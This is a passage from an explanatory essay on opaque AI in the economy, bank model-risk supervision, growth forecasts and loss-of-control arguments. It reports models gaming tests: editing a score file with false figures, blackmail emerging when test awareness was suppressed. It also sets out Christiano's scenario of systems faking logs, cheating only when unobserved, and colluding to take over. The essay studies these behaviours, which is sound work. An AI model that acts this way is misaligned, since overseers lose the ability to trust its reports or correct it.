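The results can also go out of date, so firms need to keep monitoring. Suppose the chatbot's supplier updates the model and the share of bad replies rises from 1% to 2%. If the garden-tool firm reads 200 replies a week, it should expect to find four bad ones instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten weeks it should expect about 40 instead of 20, which is hard to explain by chance, but by then customers would have received about 650 extra bad replies. The firm could find the problem sooner by reading more replies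 or by rerunning a fixed set of difficult questions after every update.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant at a fictional company, where emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some earlier models had threatened to blackmail the executive in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did, so a tester relying on that result would have passed it.

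But the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways, but Anthropic concluded that the original good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising a test. Repeating the test wouldn't have revealed this, because every run would have contained the same clues that the scenario was staged.

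Looking inside a model can therefore make a test more trustworthy, even when it explains only a small part of the model. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the scores. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures. An auditor could have caught this by checking the file, but the lens might help detect cheating that leaves less obvious traces.

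### What bank supervisors now look for

Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables doubted the traditional way of checking models, partly because of opacity. The discussions also raised doubts about the usual safeguard of having a person approve each decision, since AI agents are meant to act without waiting for approval. US supervisors have since changed their guidance in ways that partly reflect these concerns.

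On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other US regulators replaced guidance on model risk from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance still discusses how to check whether a model is conceptually sound and how to check its results. But it leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies to a scorecard or a set of boosted trees but not to a large language model, which is much harder to understand.

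The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers, and the OCC says it won't criticise banks for not following it. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its letter to supervisors, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

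The OCC knew what the guidance left out. In a spring report quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2026), it listed "lack of explainability" among the problems of advanced AI and noted that the industry's ways of checking it were still evolving. By October, US regulators were asking banks what limits they placed on AI agents, whether they could trace the agents' decisions and how they would shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

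OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating such systems. Its title is the Trump administration's term for AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the framework, a single check before launch may not be enough when a model's answers vary or its supplier can change it. The framework encourages banks to test for hallucinations, hostile inputs and different answers to similar prompts, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. It also encourages them to consider limits on what a system can do and ways to stop it quickly, since an agent can do harm while its software appears to be running normally.

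Explanation still has a place in the framework, but a smaller one. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the ability to explain or trace outputs as one of several factors examiners may consider. Others include how much harm a wrong decision could do, whether the bank could reverse it and how freely the system can act. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

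The framework also warns against approvals that amount to clicking a button. A reviewer needs the knowledge, information, authority and time to reject what the system proposes. Banks may find this difficult because the more an agent does, the less of its work one reviewer can examine properly.

These ideas are close to what the UK firms suggested, but the framework sets no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks' existing legal duties still apply, so a lender that refuses the roof loan must still give the applicant its real reasons. A good test might show that only 2% of the lender's refusals were mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal the lender's reasons for refusing her.

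The UK has been more cautious about changing its approach. Most participants in the Bank of England's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and several praised SS1/23, the Bank's existing statement on managing model risk, as pragmatic. Some thought examples of good and bad practice from supervisors would help. The FCA, which had sent observers, published such examples in October 2026.

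### Is understanding catching up?

Researchers understand more about language models than they did a year ago. In January 2026, ARC was trying to explain completely how a network with 432 weights worked, and could explain only part of it. Six months later, Anthropic's researchers, who settled for a partial explanation, were reading and changing some of the concepts in a commercial model. Because the goals differed, comparing the two results makes progress look faster than it was.

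The Jacobian lens is encouraging because it doesn't require researchers to work out what every unit does. They can run a thousand texts through a new model, calculate the averages for each layer and start reading the words the lens produces. If this works reliably on other companies' models, researchers won't have to start again with each release. They will still need experiments to determine what the words mean and whether they affect the output.

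But companies are adopting models faster than researchers can explain them. Jarred Sumner was already using Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun in May. The lens paper appeared two months later, and the newest model in it was Claude Opus 4.6. The new controls may also be late. In the Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, Michael Woodbridge of the accounting firm Grant Thornton said that AI adoption "is often outpacing the ability to put the controls in place".

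Users also depend on what developers choose to disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. Developers were least open about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens once people start using their models.

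A perfect score on this index would give customers more information for their own tests, even if no one understood the model's inner workings. A lender that knows which languages and countries are scarce in the training data can test more applications from the people most likely to be affected. The OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether suppliers must warn them before changing a model. Such a warning would at least tell a bank when its old test results may no longer apply.

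## How fast is the opaque share likely to grow?

Christiano said that if AI's economic impact doubles every year, it soon goes from billions of dollars to trillions. That would take about ten years, since ten doublings multiply the impact by 1,024. But he was describing total impact, and the opaque share also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows, including the work done by people and well-understood systems.

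### What steady growth would imply

Suppose opaque systems account for a share *s* of economic value. If this value grows by a factor of *G* each year and everything else grows by a factor of *H*, then after *t* years:

*opaque share = s × Gᵗ / (s × Gᵗ + (1 − s) × Hᵗ)*

If the opaque share of the economy starts at 1% and the opaque part doubles every year while the rest grows by 3% a year, opaque systems will account for just over half after seven years. For every 100 units of value at the start, the opaque part will have grown from 1 unit to 128, and the rest from 99 to about 122. If the opaque part grows by 30% a year instead, it will take about 20 years to reach half.

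| Growth of the opaque part | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 30% a year | 10.3 | 19.7 | 29.2 |

In both rows the share takes slightly longer to rise from 1% to 10% than from 10% to 50%, so a small share today doesn't show that growth is slow.

Seven years of annual doubling would require an extraordinary boom or loss of business for everyone else. In the doubling case, the whole economy grows to 2.5 times its size in seven years, or about 14% a year. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). If the whole economy keeps growing at only 3% a year while the opaque part doubles annually, opaque systems have to take over existing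 work. They would make up half the economy in about six years, and everything else would have shrunk by 40%.

Growth rates also tend to fall as a sector gets bigger. A company can double a small amount of computing power by buying chips, but later doublings need power stations. New US power plants take a median of about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, up from less than two in 2008, according to a 2026 report by the consultancy McKinsey. Microsoft has had AI chips it couldn't use because it didn't have enough data-centre space with power. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data-centre projects worth about $130 billion.

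Companies have removed obstacles to growth before. In 2023 the main shortage was in capacity for packaging AI chips with their memory, and the manufacturer TSMC then expanded its capacity at record speed. It isn't safe to assume that growth will continue, or that it must slow by a certain date.

### When a machine takes over a task

Economists often study automation by dividing production into tasks. In the simplest version, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper:

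*use a machine if machine's hourly cost / its hourly output < wage / worker's hourly output*

Suppose the garden-tool firm pays a packer £15 an hour to pack ten parcels an hour, or £1.50 each. A robot that rents for £40 an hour and packs 25 parcels would cost £1.60 each, so the packer keeps the job. When a new model packs 27 for the same rent, the cost falls to £1.48 and the firm switches.

At first the firm saves only 2p per parcel. But if robots improve by 10% a year and packers don't, the robot's cost falls to 57p per parcel after ten years. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows more generally that when firms switch as soon as a machine becomes cheaper, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gains come later because machines improve faster than people.

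The two economists, both at Stanford, estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. They also calculate that about 87% of the growth in US business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but firms had never automated any others.

They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. To get these figures, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", so the percentages are rough. Over the same period, the share of income going to owners of machines and other capital rose only from 35% to 42%.

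### Why a share of tasks is not a share of value

The two shares can move so differently because a task that becomes cheaper may also take up less of the budget. Suppose the garden-tool firm spends £1,000 a year on product descriptions and £1,000 on product photographs, and then a language model makes descriptions a hundred times cheaper. If the firm buys ten times as much text, with longer descriptions in more languages, its spending on descriptions still falls to £100. It still needs the photographs, so descriptions fall from 50% of the combined budget to 9%.

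Economists measure how readily buyers switch with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one task's price falls by 1% relative to another's, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. For larger changes:

*new relative spending = old relative spending × (relative price)^(1 − σ)*

In the example, σ is 0.5 and the relative price is 1/100, so relative spending falls to (1/100)^0.5, or a tenth. Other elasticities give very different results for the same fall in price:

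| Elasticity | Relative quantity | Relative spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times as much | Falls to 1/25 |
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | Falls to 1/10 |
| 1 | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| 2 | 10,000 times as much | 100 times as much |

Computers seem to belong in the upper half of this table. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently.

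If opaque systems do a fixed set of tasks and get cheaper, their share of spending falls even as people use them more. Their share can rise only if they spread to new tasks quickly enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models these two effects for machines that improve as they collect data. In the model, the spread to new tasks outweighs the fall in prices when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, or only slightly better than poor. This result is theoretical, but it fits the US record, in which capital's share of income rose while the price of computing fell sharply.

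A task can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending. The firm spends £100 on descriptions, but without them customers wouldn't know what they were buying.

### How much could bottlenecks hold back growth?

Economists call tasks that hold back everything else weak links, or O-rings, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones and Tonetti use a simple formula to show how much they matter. Suppose machines suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If those tasks used to take a share *s* of spending, then:

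*output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. About two-thirds of income goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this, or a third of the economy, pays for work that someone could do at a computer. The formula gives these increases in output:

| Elasticity | Free software | Free cognitive work of every kind |
|---|---|---|
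| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. Many studies have estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour, and a review of them finds an average elasticity of about 0.3, though some recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. Computers' falling share of income also suggests a low elasticity between tasks.

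Both kinds of evidence come from a time when machines couldn't do most mental work. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) points out that the impact of better chips and free online services was limited because they depended on people's time and attention. AI might replace the people as well. The old estimates may still apply to choices between AI and, say, land or steel, but it is less clear that they apply to choices between one kind of office work and another.

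The economist Coey (2026) raises three other objections to Jones and Tonetti's model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the model, new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where it would be most profitable. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Finally, it leaves out digital workers, whose number would grow with investment and who could directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

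His first objection may matter most for the opaque share. The last tasks to be automated are expensive, so a company that automates one of them immediately gains a large share of spending. That share would shrink only as the price fell.

### What AI suppliers earn

AI companies' revenue is the most obvious measure of opaque systems' current share of the economy. Korinek, of the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey, of the Bank of Canada, estimated this revenue for the US without adding up company accounts. Korinek did the work outside his job at Anthropic.

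The estimate of the "AI economy" starts from how much electricity AI data centres are thought to use, and works out how many hours the chips must have run. Multiplying those hours by rental prices gives the value of the computing. Nobody publishes how companies divide their computing, so the estimate assumes that half goes to training and research and half to answering users. It multiplies the second half by 1.5 to approximate sales of AI services, based on what is known of companies' profit margins. The "AI economy" is then these sales plus the value of the computing used for training and research, minus electricity and staff costs.

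| US, in billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| AI services revenue | 28 | 68 | 164 |
| AI economy | 42 | 102 | 251 |

The 2025 total is about the size of US passenger airlines' revenue. US GDP was roughly $30 trillion, so AI services were about 0.5% of GDP and the whole AI economy was about 0.8%. These chips mostly run large neural networks, so nearly all of the total counts toward the opaque share.

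That is close to the 1% in the opening example. The AI economy has grown by about 145% a year. At that rate it would exceed today's US GDP in 2031, so growth has to slow. If it only doubled each year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would pass half of the total in about 2033. If it grew by 30% a year, it would do so in about 2046.

But suppliers' revenue is a poor measure of how much work their systems do. The garden-tool firm's chatbot makes most of the firm's automated decisions, yet its supplier earns £56 a month from it, at £0.002 a message. If the firm used a free version, the supplier would earn nothing from it.

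Small US businesses that use AI also tend to spend little on it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its US training programme for small businesses. Of those who used AI, 73% used only free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

Revenue can also overstate the growth of opaque work. When a company uses a paid model to write an ordinary program, the supplier's revenue goes up, but the company then runs a program that people could read. Suppliers also spend money on training in the hope of future sales, but that spending does no work for customers yet.

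### More AI for each dollar

Falling prices also make growth harder to measure. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model available at each level of performance and found that the price of a given amount of text fell by about 97% a year. Models also wrote answers about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer fell by about 94%, or roughly 16-fold. Since spending rose about 2.4-fold, customers received around 39 times as much AI output each year as the year before, adjusted for quality.

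Under the weak-link formula, with an elasticity of 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks, a 16-fold fall in price should cut relative spending about sevenfold. Spending more than doubled instead. People may be giving AI new tasks faster than the old ones are getting cheaper, or AI may substitute for other work more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume. The estimate also starts from the supply of computing, so some of the growth could be capacity that companies have built ahead of demand.

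The 39-fold figure depends on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. A model that scores better on them doesn't necessarily do more useful work, and many people use powerful models for simple tasks. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the extra quality had passed into finished goods and services, it would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They treat this as an upper bound and don't claim that official figures have missed that much growth.

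Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the paper in his newsletter, Import AI. He wrote that people working in AI find it impossible to reconcile what the technology can do with an economy that stays normal. One reader replied that GDP measures what has already happened, so we shouldn't expect it to warn of a change. Both may be right, since a sector worth 0.8% of GDP can more than double without changing the total much.

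### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In the survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. If adoption follows the same kind of curve as the share formula, half of US businesses will be using AI by about the end of 2028.

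Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts averages over six surveys, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Willison also marks a break in the series, because the Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, then widened the question to any business function. Joining the two series therefore produces a jump that comes from the change in wording.

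Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisations used it regularly. The Census figure is lower partly because it counts small and large employers equally, and small ones are less likely to use AI.

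These percentages include businesses that use even one chatbot, so they don't measure the opaque share. Figures for how extensively businesses use AI are much smaller. More than two-thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI regularly, but on average for only 1.5 hours a week. Apart from a small group of high performers, only about a quarter of McKinsey's respondents reported redesigning their work around AI rather than adding it to existing processes. Of the Goldman Sachs graduates, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

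Agents, which could take over whole processes, are so far less common among small firms than the UK financial surveys might suggest. Only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had adopted them. The owners surveyed had chosen to attend a business course, so the figure for ordinary small firms is probably lower.

AI systems are improving much faster than firms are reorganising. McKinsey reports that the length of task AI can reliably handle, measured by how long the task would take a human expert, has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2023. At the four-month rate, task length grows eightfold each year, so a system limited to one-hour tasks would handle a full day's work after one year and more than a week's after two.

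But the share of work it can do doesn't grow eightfold. Most messages to the garden-tool firm take five minutes to answer, so a system that can work for an hour already covers them. One that can work for eight hours might also do the monthly accounts, and one that can work for 64 might also do the spring catalogue. How much each doubling adds depends on how much of a firm's work consists of long tasks. McKinsey thinks today's technologies could in theory automate more than half of working hours in the US, Europe and Latin America, but firms have used them to automate far less.

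### Slow and fast forecasts

Few forecasters predict the opaque share itself. They predict economic growth, or how much work AI will do, and their answers differ enormously.

| Forecast | Prediction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, if AI continues past automation | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 | The remaining human tasks hold back output |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | AI raises productivity at their firms by 1.4% in three years | Their own expectations for their firms |
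| Jones and Tonetti, if the whole economy automates like the computer industry | Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 | Machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 | Automation arrives earlier |
| Davidson and colleagues | Growth could accelerate without limit within six years | AI speeds up research, including research on AI |

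Jones and Tonetti also describe two estimates from 2024 that cover only the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated 0.7.

Forecasts of slow growth are based on history and on how many things must change together. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that economic growth can't accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist adds that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics take time to adapt.

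The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this but expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to consider. It discusses a version of the fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but expects more than twice as much.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of model Coey asked for, with separate but connected areas of research. Better AI speeds up research in other fields, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these effects are stronger than the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In the simulation, this takes less than six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of research elsewhere. The model includes bottlenecks, but they don't prevent this result if automation spreads to new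 tasks fast enough.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the debate, explains that the two sides disagree about this condition. They mostly agree that bottlenecks exist, but not on whether automation will outpace them. A simulation can't settle that because its author has to choose how fast automation proceeds. So far, the evidence on adoption favours those who expect slow change. The growth in the length of tasks AI can complete favours those who expect fast change, but only if firms make use of it. Davidson and colleagues' summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, also says the boost to the wider economy depends on companies deploying AI throughout it.

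Small differences in assumptions can greatly change the machines' share of value. Jones and Tonetti modeled three versions of the distant future. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100%. If 3% of tasks always need a person, capital's share eventually falls towards zero, because almost all spending goes to those few tasks. If people's tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share stays near 37%. In the slow scenario, growth looks the same in all three versions for 75 years, so no one could tell from today's growth figures which one is coming.

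More than 200 economists, including Acemoglu and 15 other Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Korinek, one of the organisers, said "we are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Even current exposure to AI is hard to measure. Lichtenberg describes five ways of scoring a job's exposure, and their results differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs people most often expect AI to affect.

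### New work, human work and old automation

The AI sector can grow without replacing systems that people understand. Opaque systems can do work that nobody did before, take over work from people, or replace simpler automation. The garden-tool firm, whose automated systems handle £500,000 a month and whose staff handle the same amount, could use opaque systems in any of these ways.

| What the firm does | Opaque share of all its money | Money handled by well-understood systems |
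|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2% | £480,000 |
| Has a language model send 10,000 personal gardening tips a month | 2% | £480,000 |
| Gives an agent £100,000 of wholesale orders that staff used to handle | 12% | £480,000 |
| Replaces the reordering rule with a neural network | 32% | £180,000 |

If each gardening tip counts as one automated decision, the tips raise the opaque share of such decisions from 70% to 76%, but no money passes through them. The wholesale agent takes over work that staff used to do, and the old systems stay in place. Only the neural network for reordering replaces a system that people understood.

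The task model counts both rules and neural networks as machines, so the automated share of tasks stays the same when a firm replaces one with the other. A forecast of faster automation is therefore mainly about human work, and it doesn't help much in predicting what will happen to scorecards and PID controllers.

Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023 suggests a rough limit on the opaque share. Most of those machines were presumably ordinary equipment and software. If opaque AI took over every remaining human task but replaced no existing machine, it would do 19% of tasks. Workers earned about 58% of income for those tasks, so they are worth much more than 19% of income, at least until competition lowers their price. To do more than 19% of tasks, opaque AI would have to replace machines or the programs that control them. The limit assumes a fixed list of tasks,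 so AI that does entirely new work could exceed it.

Recent growth seems to have come mostly from new work and from help with work that people still do. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed their workforce, while 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added some. A Census Bureau research paper found that two-thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to assist with tasks and only 2% reported job cuts, according to an AI-assisted summary in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. UK financial firms also appear to have added generative AI while keeping their older models.

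If this continues, the opaque share of systems and decisions will rise fastest, because a cheap chatbot counts as much as anything else in those measures. The opaque share of value will rise more slowly until firms trust agents with orders, payments and contracts that people now handle. Firms could do so within a few years if the task-length trend continues, but the executives who would have to approve it expect AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7% over the next three years.

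Well-understood systems are less likely to be replaced than that figure might suggest, because a working rule costs almost nothing to keep. The risk is highest when a firm redesigns a whole process. A firm can add a language model to its stock system and leave the reordering rule in place, but it may switch the rule off if it hands the entire job to an AI agent. About a quarter of McKinsey's respondents had redesigned work in some way, but the published results don't show how many older programs they retired.

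## What follows if no one understands the systems that do the work, and is that new?

If an AI agent runs a firm's whole stock system well, the shelves stay full and nobody wants the old reordering rule back. Christiano worries that once many organisations have handed such systems to AI, people could become unable to notice or correct serious faults, and that in the worst case AI systems could take control from them.

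### From not understanding to losing control

The argument in his talk has roughly five steps:

1. As AI systems do more of the work in a domain, fewer people understand it well enough to judge individual decisions.
2. People therefore train and select the systems by rewarding good results.
3. People also find it harder to notice faults and step in, so they rely on other AI systems to do most of the monitoring.
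4. Some systems trained in this way may learn to tamper with the measurements, or to behave well only while people can still correct them.
5. If many systems share that flaw, including the monitors, they may all turn against people at the same time.

Lack of understanding explains why people would rely on results and on AI monitors, but not why a system would turn against them. For that to happen, the system has to learn the wrong behavior from its rewards. Christiano said a system might score well without doing the job by flattering the people who score it, writing code that defeats their tests, faking the logs, or tampering with a server so that nobody can find out what happened. When people catch such a trick, they give it a low score, which may teach the system either to be honest or to avoid getting caught. Christiano said it was unclear which.

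Suppose the garden-tool firm trains an agent to settle complaints, and an honest settlement earns 10 points. A faked record of a satisfied customer earns 15 points if nobody checks it and loses 20 if somebody does. Staff check 30% of cases. An agent that always fakes the record averages 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 15 = 4.5 points, so training discourages it. But an agent that can tell which cases staff will check, and fakes records only in the others, averages 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 15 = 13.5 points. Training would favour this agent over an honest one, and staff would find nothing wrong in the cases they checked.

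A single system that misbehaves may not cause much trouble, because other AI systems would oppose it or alert people. That protection fails if most of them have the same flaw. Christiano compared the situation to a revolt or coup, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others will do. Suppose it takes 60 of the 100 most capable systems to overpower people. If 25 try, they fail, and the other 75 do better by behaving well. But if a war has weakened people's control so much that 20 systems are enough, the same 25 succeed, and the others have little reason to keep behaving well.

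He was also uneasy about the obvious remedy of punishing systems for their failures. If people punish only the failures they manage to reverse, a system may learn to misbehave only on a scale that people can't reverse.

Christiano didn't think it inherently bad if only AI systems understand something. Even in his optimistic scenarios, AI systems could eventually take over by acting together, but they don't try, either because the danger turned out not to exist or because people dealt with it first. He called the ways training might go wrong plausible, and expected clear experimental evidence in advance if they were real. He also thought in 2023 that people would probably be all right if every deep-learning system then in use turned on them at once. Organisations have since given such systems much more to do, so that judgement may be out of date.

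### Which steps have evidence?

There is good evidence that organisations judge opaque systems by results. Bank supervisors have begun to put more weight on testing outcomes, and Kuaishou chooses its recommenders by viewing time. But lack of understanding is only one reason companies run such trials. They would run them even if they understood every model perfectly, because they are paid for results.

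AI also already monitors AI. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers came to cover 84% of code changes, while the share that people reviewed fell to 68%. That share fell because of the volume of code, not its difficulty, so the company could in principle hire more reviewers. People can correct some faults even in systems they can't explain. Kuaishou's engineers reduced the number of content-farm videos without knowing what in the model had favoured them, though they had to notice the videos first.

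An AI monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose 280 of the garden-tool firm's 28,000 monthly chatbot replies are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of them, leaving 28. A second monitor that also catches 90%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would leave about three. But if both monitors use the same model and misread the same kinds of reply, the second may catch none of the remaining 28.

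Tests have produced small examples of the behaviour in the fourth step. Claude Opus 4.6 entered false scores in one audit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well in another test partly because it recognised that it was being tested. These cases are good evidence that training can produce such tricks, but much weaker evidence that a system would seek control over people, since a model can fake a score in one task without any wider aim.

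Christiano also predicted that early warnings might not change much. He said people wouldn't give up language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. Models have since threatened blackmail in staged tests, and companies have kept releasing new models.

Shared flaws are likely, because many firms rent their models from the same few suppliers. Similar systems can also act in parallel without an agreement, as the pricing agents of Fish and colleagues did. But keeping a price high is far easier than overpowering a government. The idea that the most capable systems from rival companies would all act against people at once is still a conjecture.

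### Getting what one can measure

Christiano described a slower kind of failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well.

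Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expected the measurable goals to win. The economist Robin Hanson quotes some of the essay's examples in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, in which companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. People can fix the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to tell which measures still work, and they hand that job to AI too. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really do get richer for some time.

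This part of the essay adds a danger that the talk mostly leaves aside, one that can arise without any system deceiving anyone or seeking control. Suppose the garden-tool firm rewards its chatbot for reducing complaints. The chatbot could do this by sorting out late parcels, or by replying so tediously that customers give up. If the firm looks only at the number of complaints, it can't tell which the chatbot is doing.

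The essay's other part describes systems that do seek influence and make themselves useful until a crisis in which people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. However, Christiano wrote in a comment on the essay that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Hanson objected that economists have long studied what happens when someone hires an agent whose work they can't fully observe. Such agents usually gain something at their employer's expense, but he expected this loss to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an employer loses £10 on work worth £100 and £100 on work worth £1,000, the employer is still £810 better off with the bigger job. He also pointed out that economists typically model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest losses, and he gave the example of a twelve-year-old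 monarch, who doesn't obviously do worse by choosing cleverer ministers.

Christiano replied that he didn't expect unusually large losses either. He thought people would probably be richer in absolute terms unless there was a conflict. He worried that AI systems would accumulate wealth and influence from many ordinary-sized gains, leaving people with a smaller share of control over the future. The models Hanson relied on don't cover what agents later do with their gains. Nearly all also assume that the employer knows every action open to the agent, and very few make the agent more capable than the employer. They are therefore weak evidence about AI in either direction, although Hanson seems right that ability alone doesn't make an agent worse to employ.

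### When institutions stop needing people

An institution has a reason to look after people whose work it needs. If a government raises two-thirds of its taxes from wages, for example, a policy that impoverishes workers also ruins its budget. If AI does the work and most of the tax comes from data centres, the same policy costs the government much less revenue.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have stayed in line with human interests partly because they depend on human work and thought. People also have direct means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and a loss in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on changing laws, which can make it easier to replace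 more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible even without a sudden takeover.

Opacity matters less here than in Christiano's talk. A government that replaced all its clerks with rule engines would need its citizens less, even if every citizen could read the rules. Opacity makes the problem worse because people find it harder to object to a decision that nobody can explain. But understanding the systems would not by itself restore people's bargaining power.

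David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares people's position with that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but mostly missed out on a huge new source of wealth.

The question of who is in charge may arise well before machines replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Suppose a copywriter at the garden-tool firm lets a model draft her advertisements, and approves pushier ones than she would have written. If they sell more shears, rival firms may have to copy them, and advertising would then move away from what the people who make it would choose. According to the study, accepting a model's advice becomes a problem if the results systematically depart from people's values and still win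 in the market.

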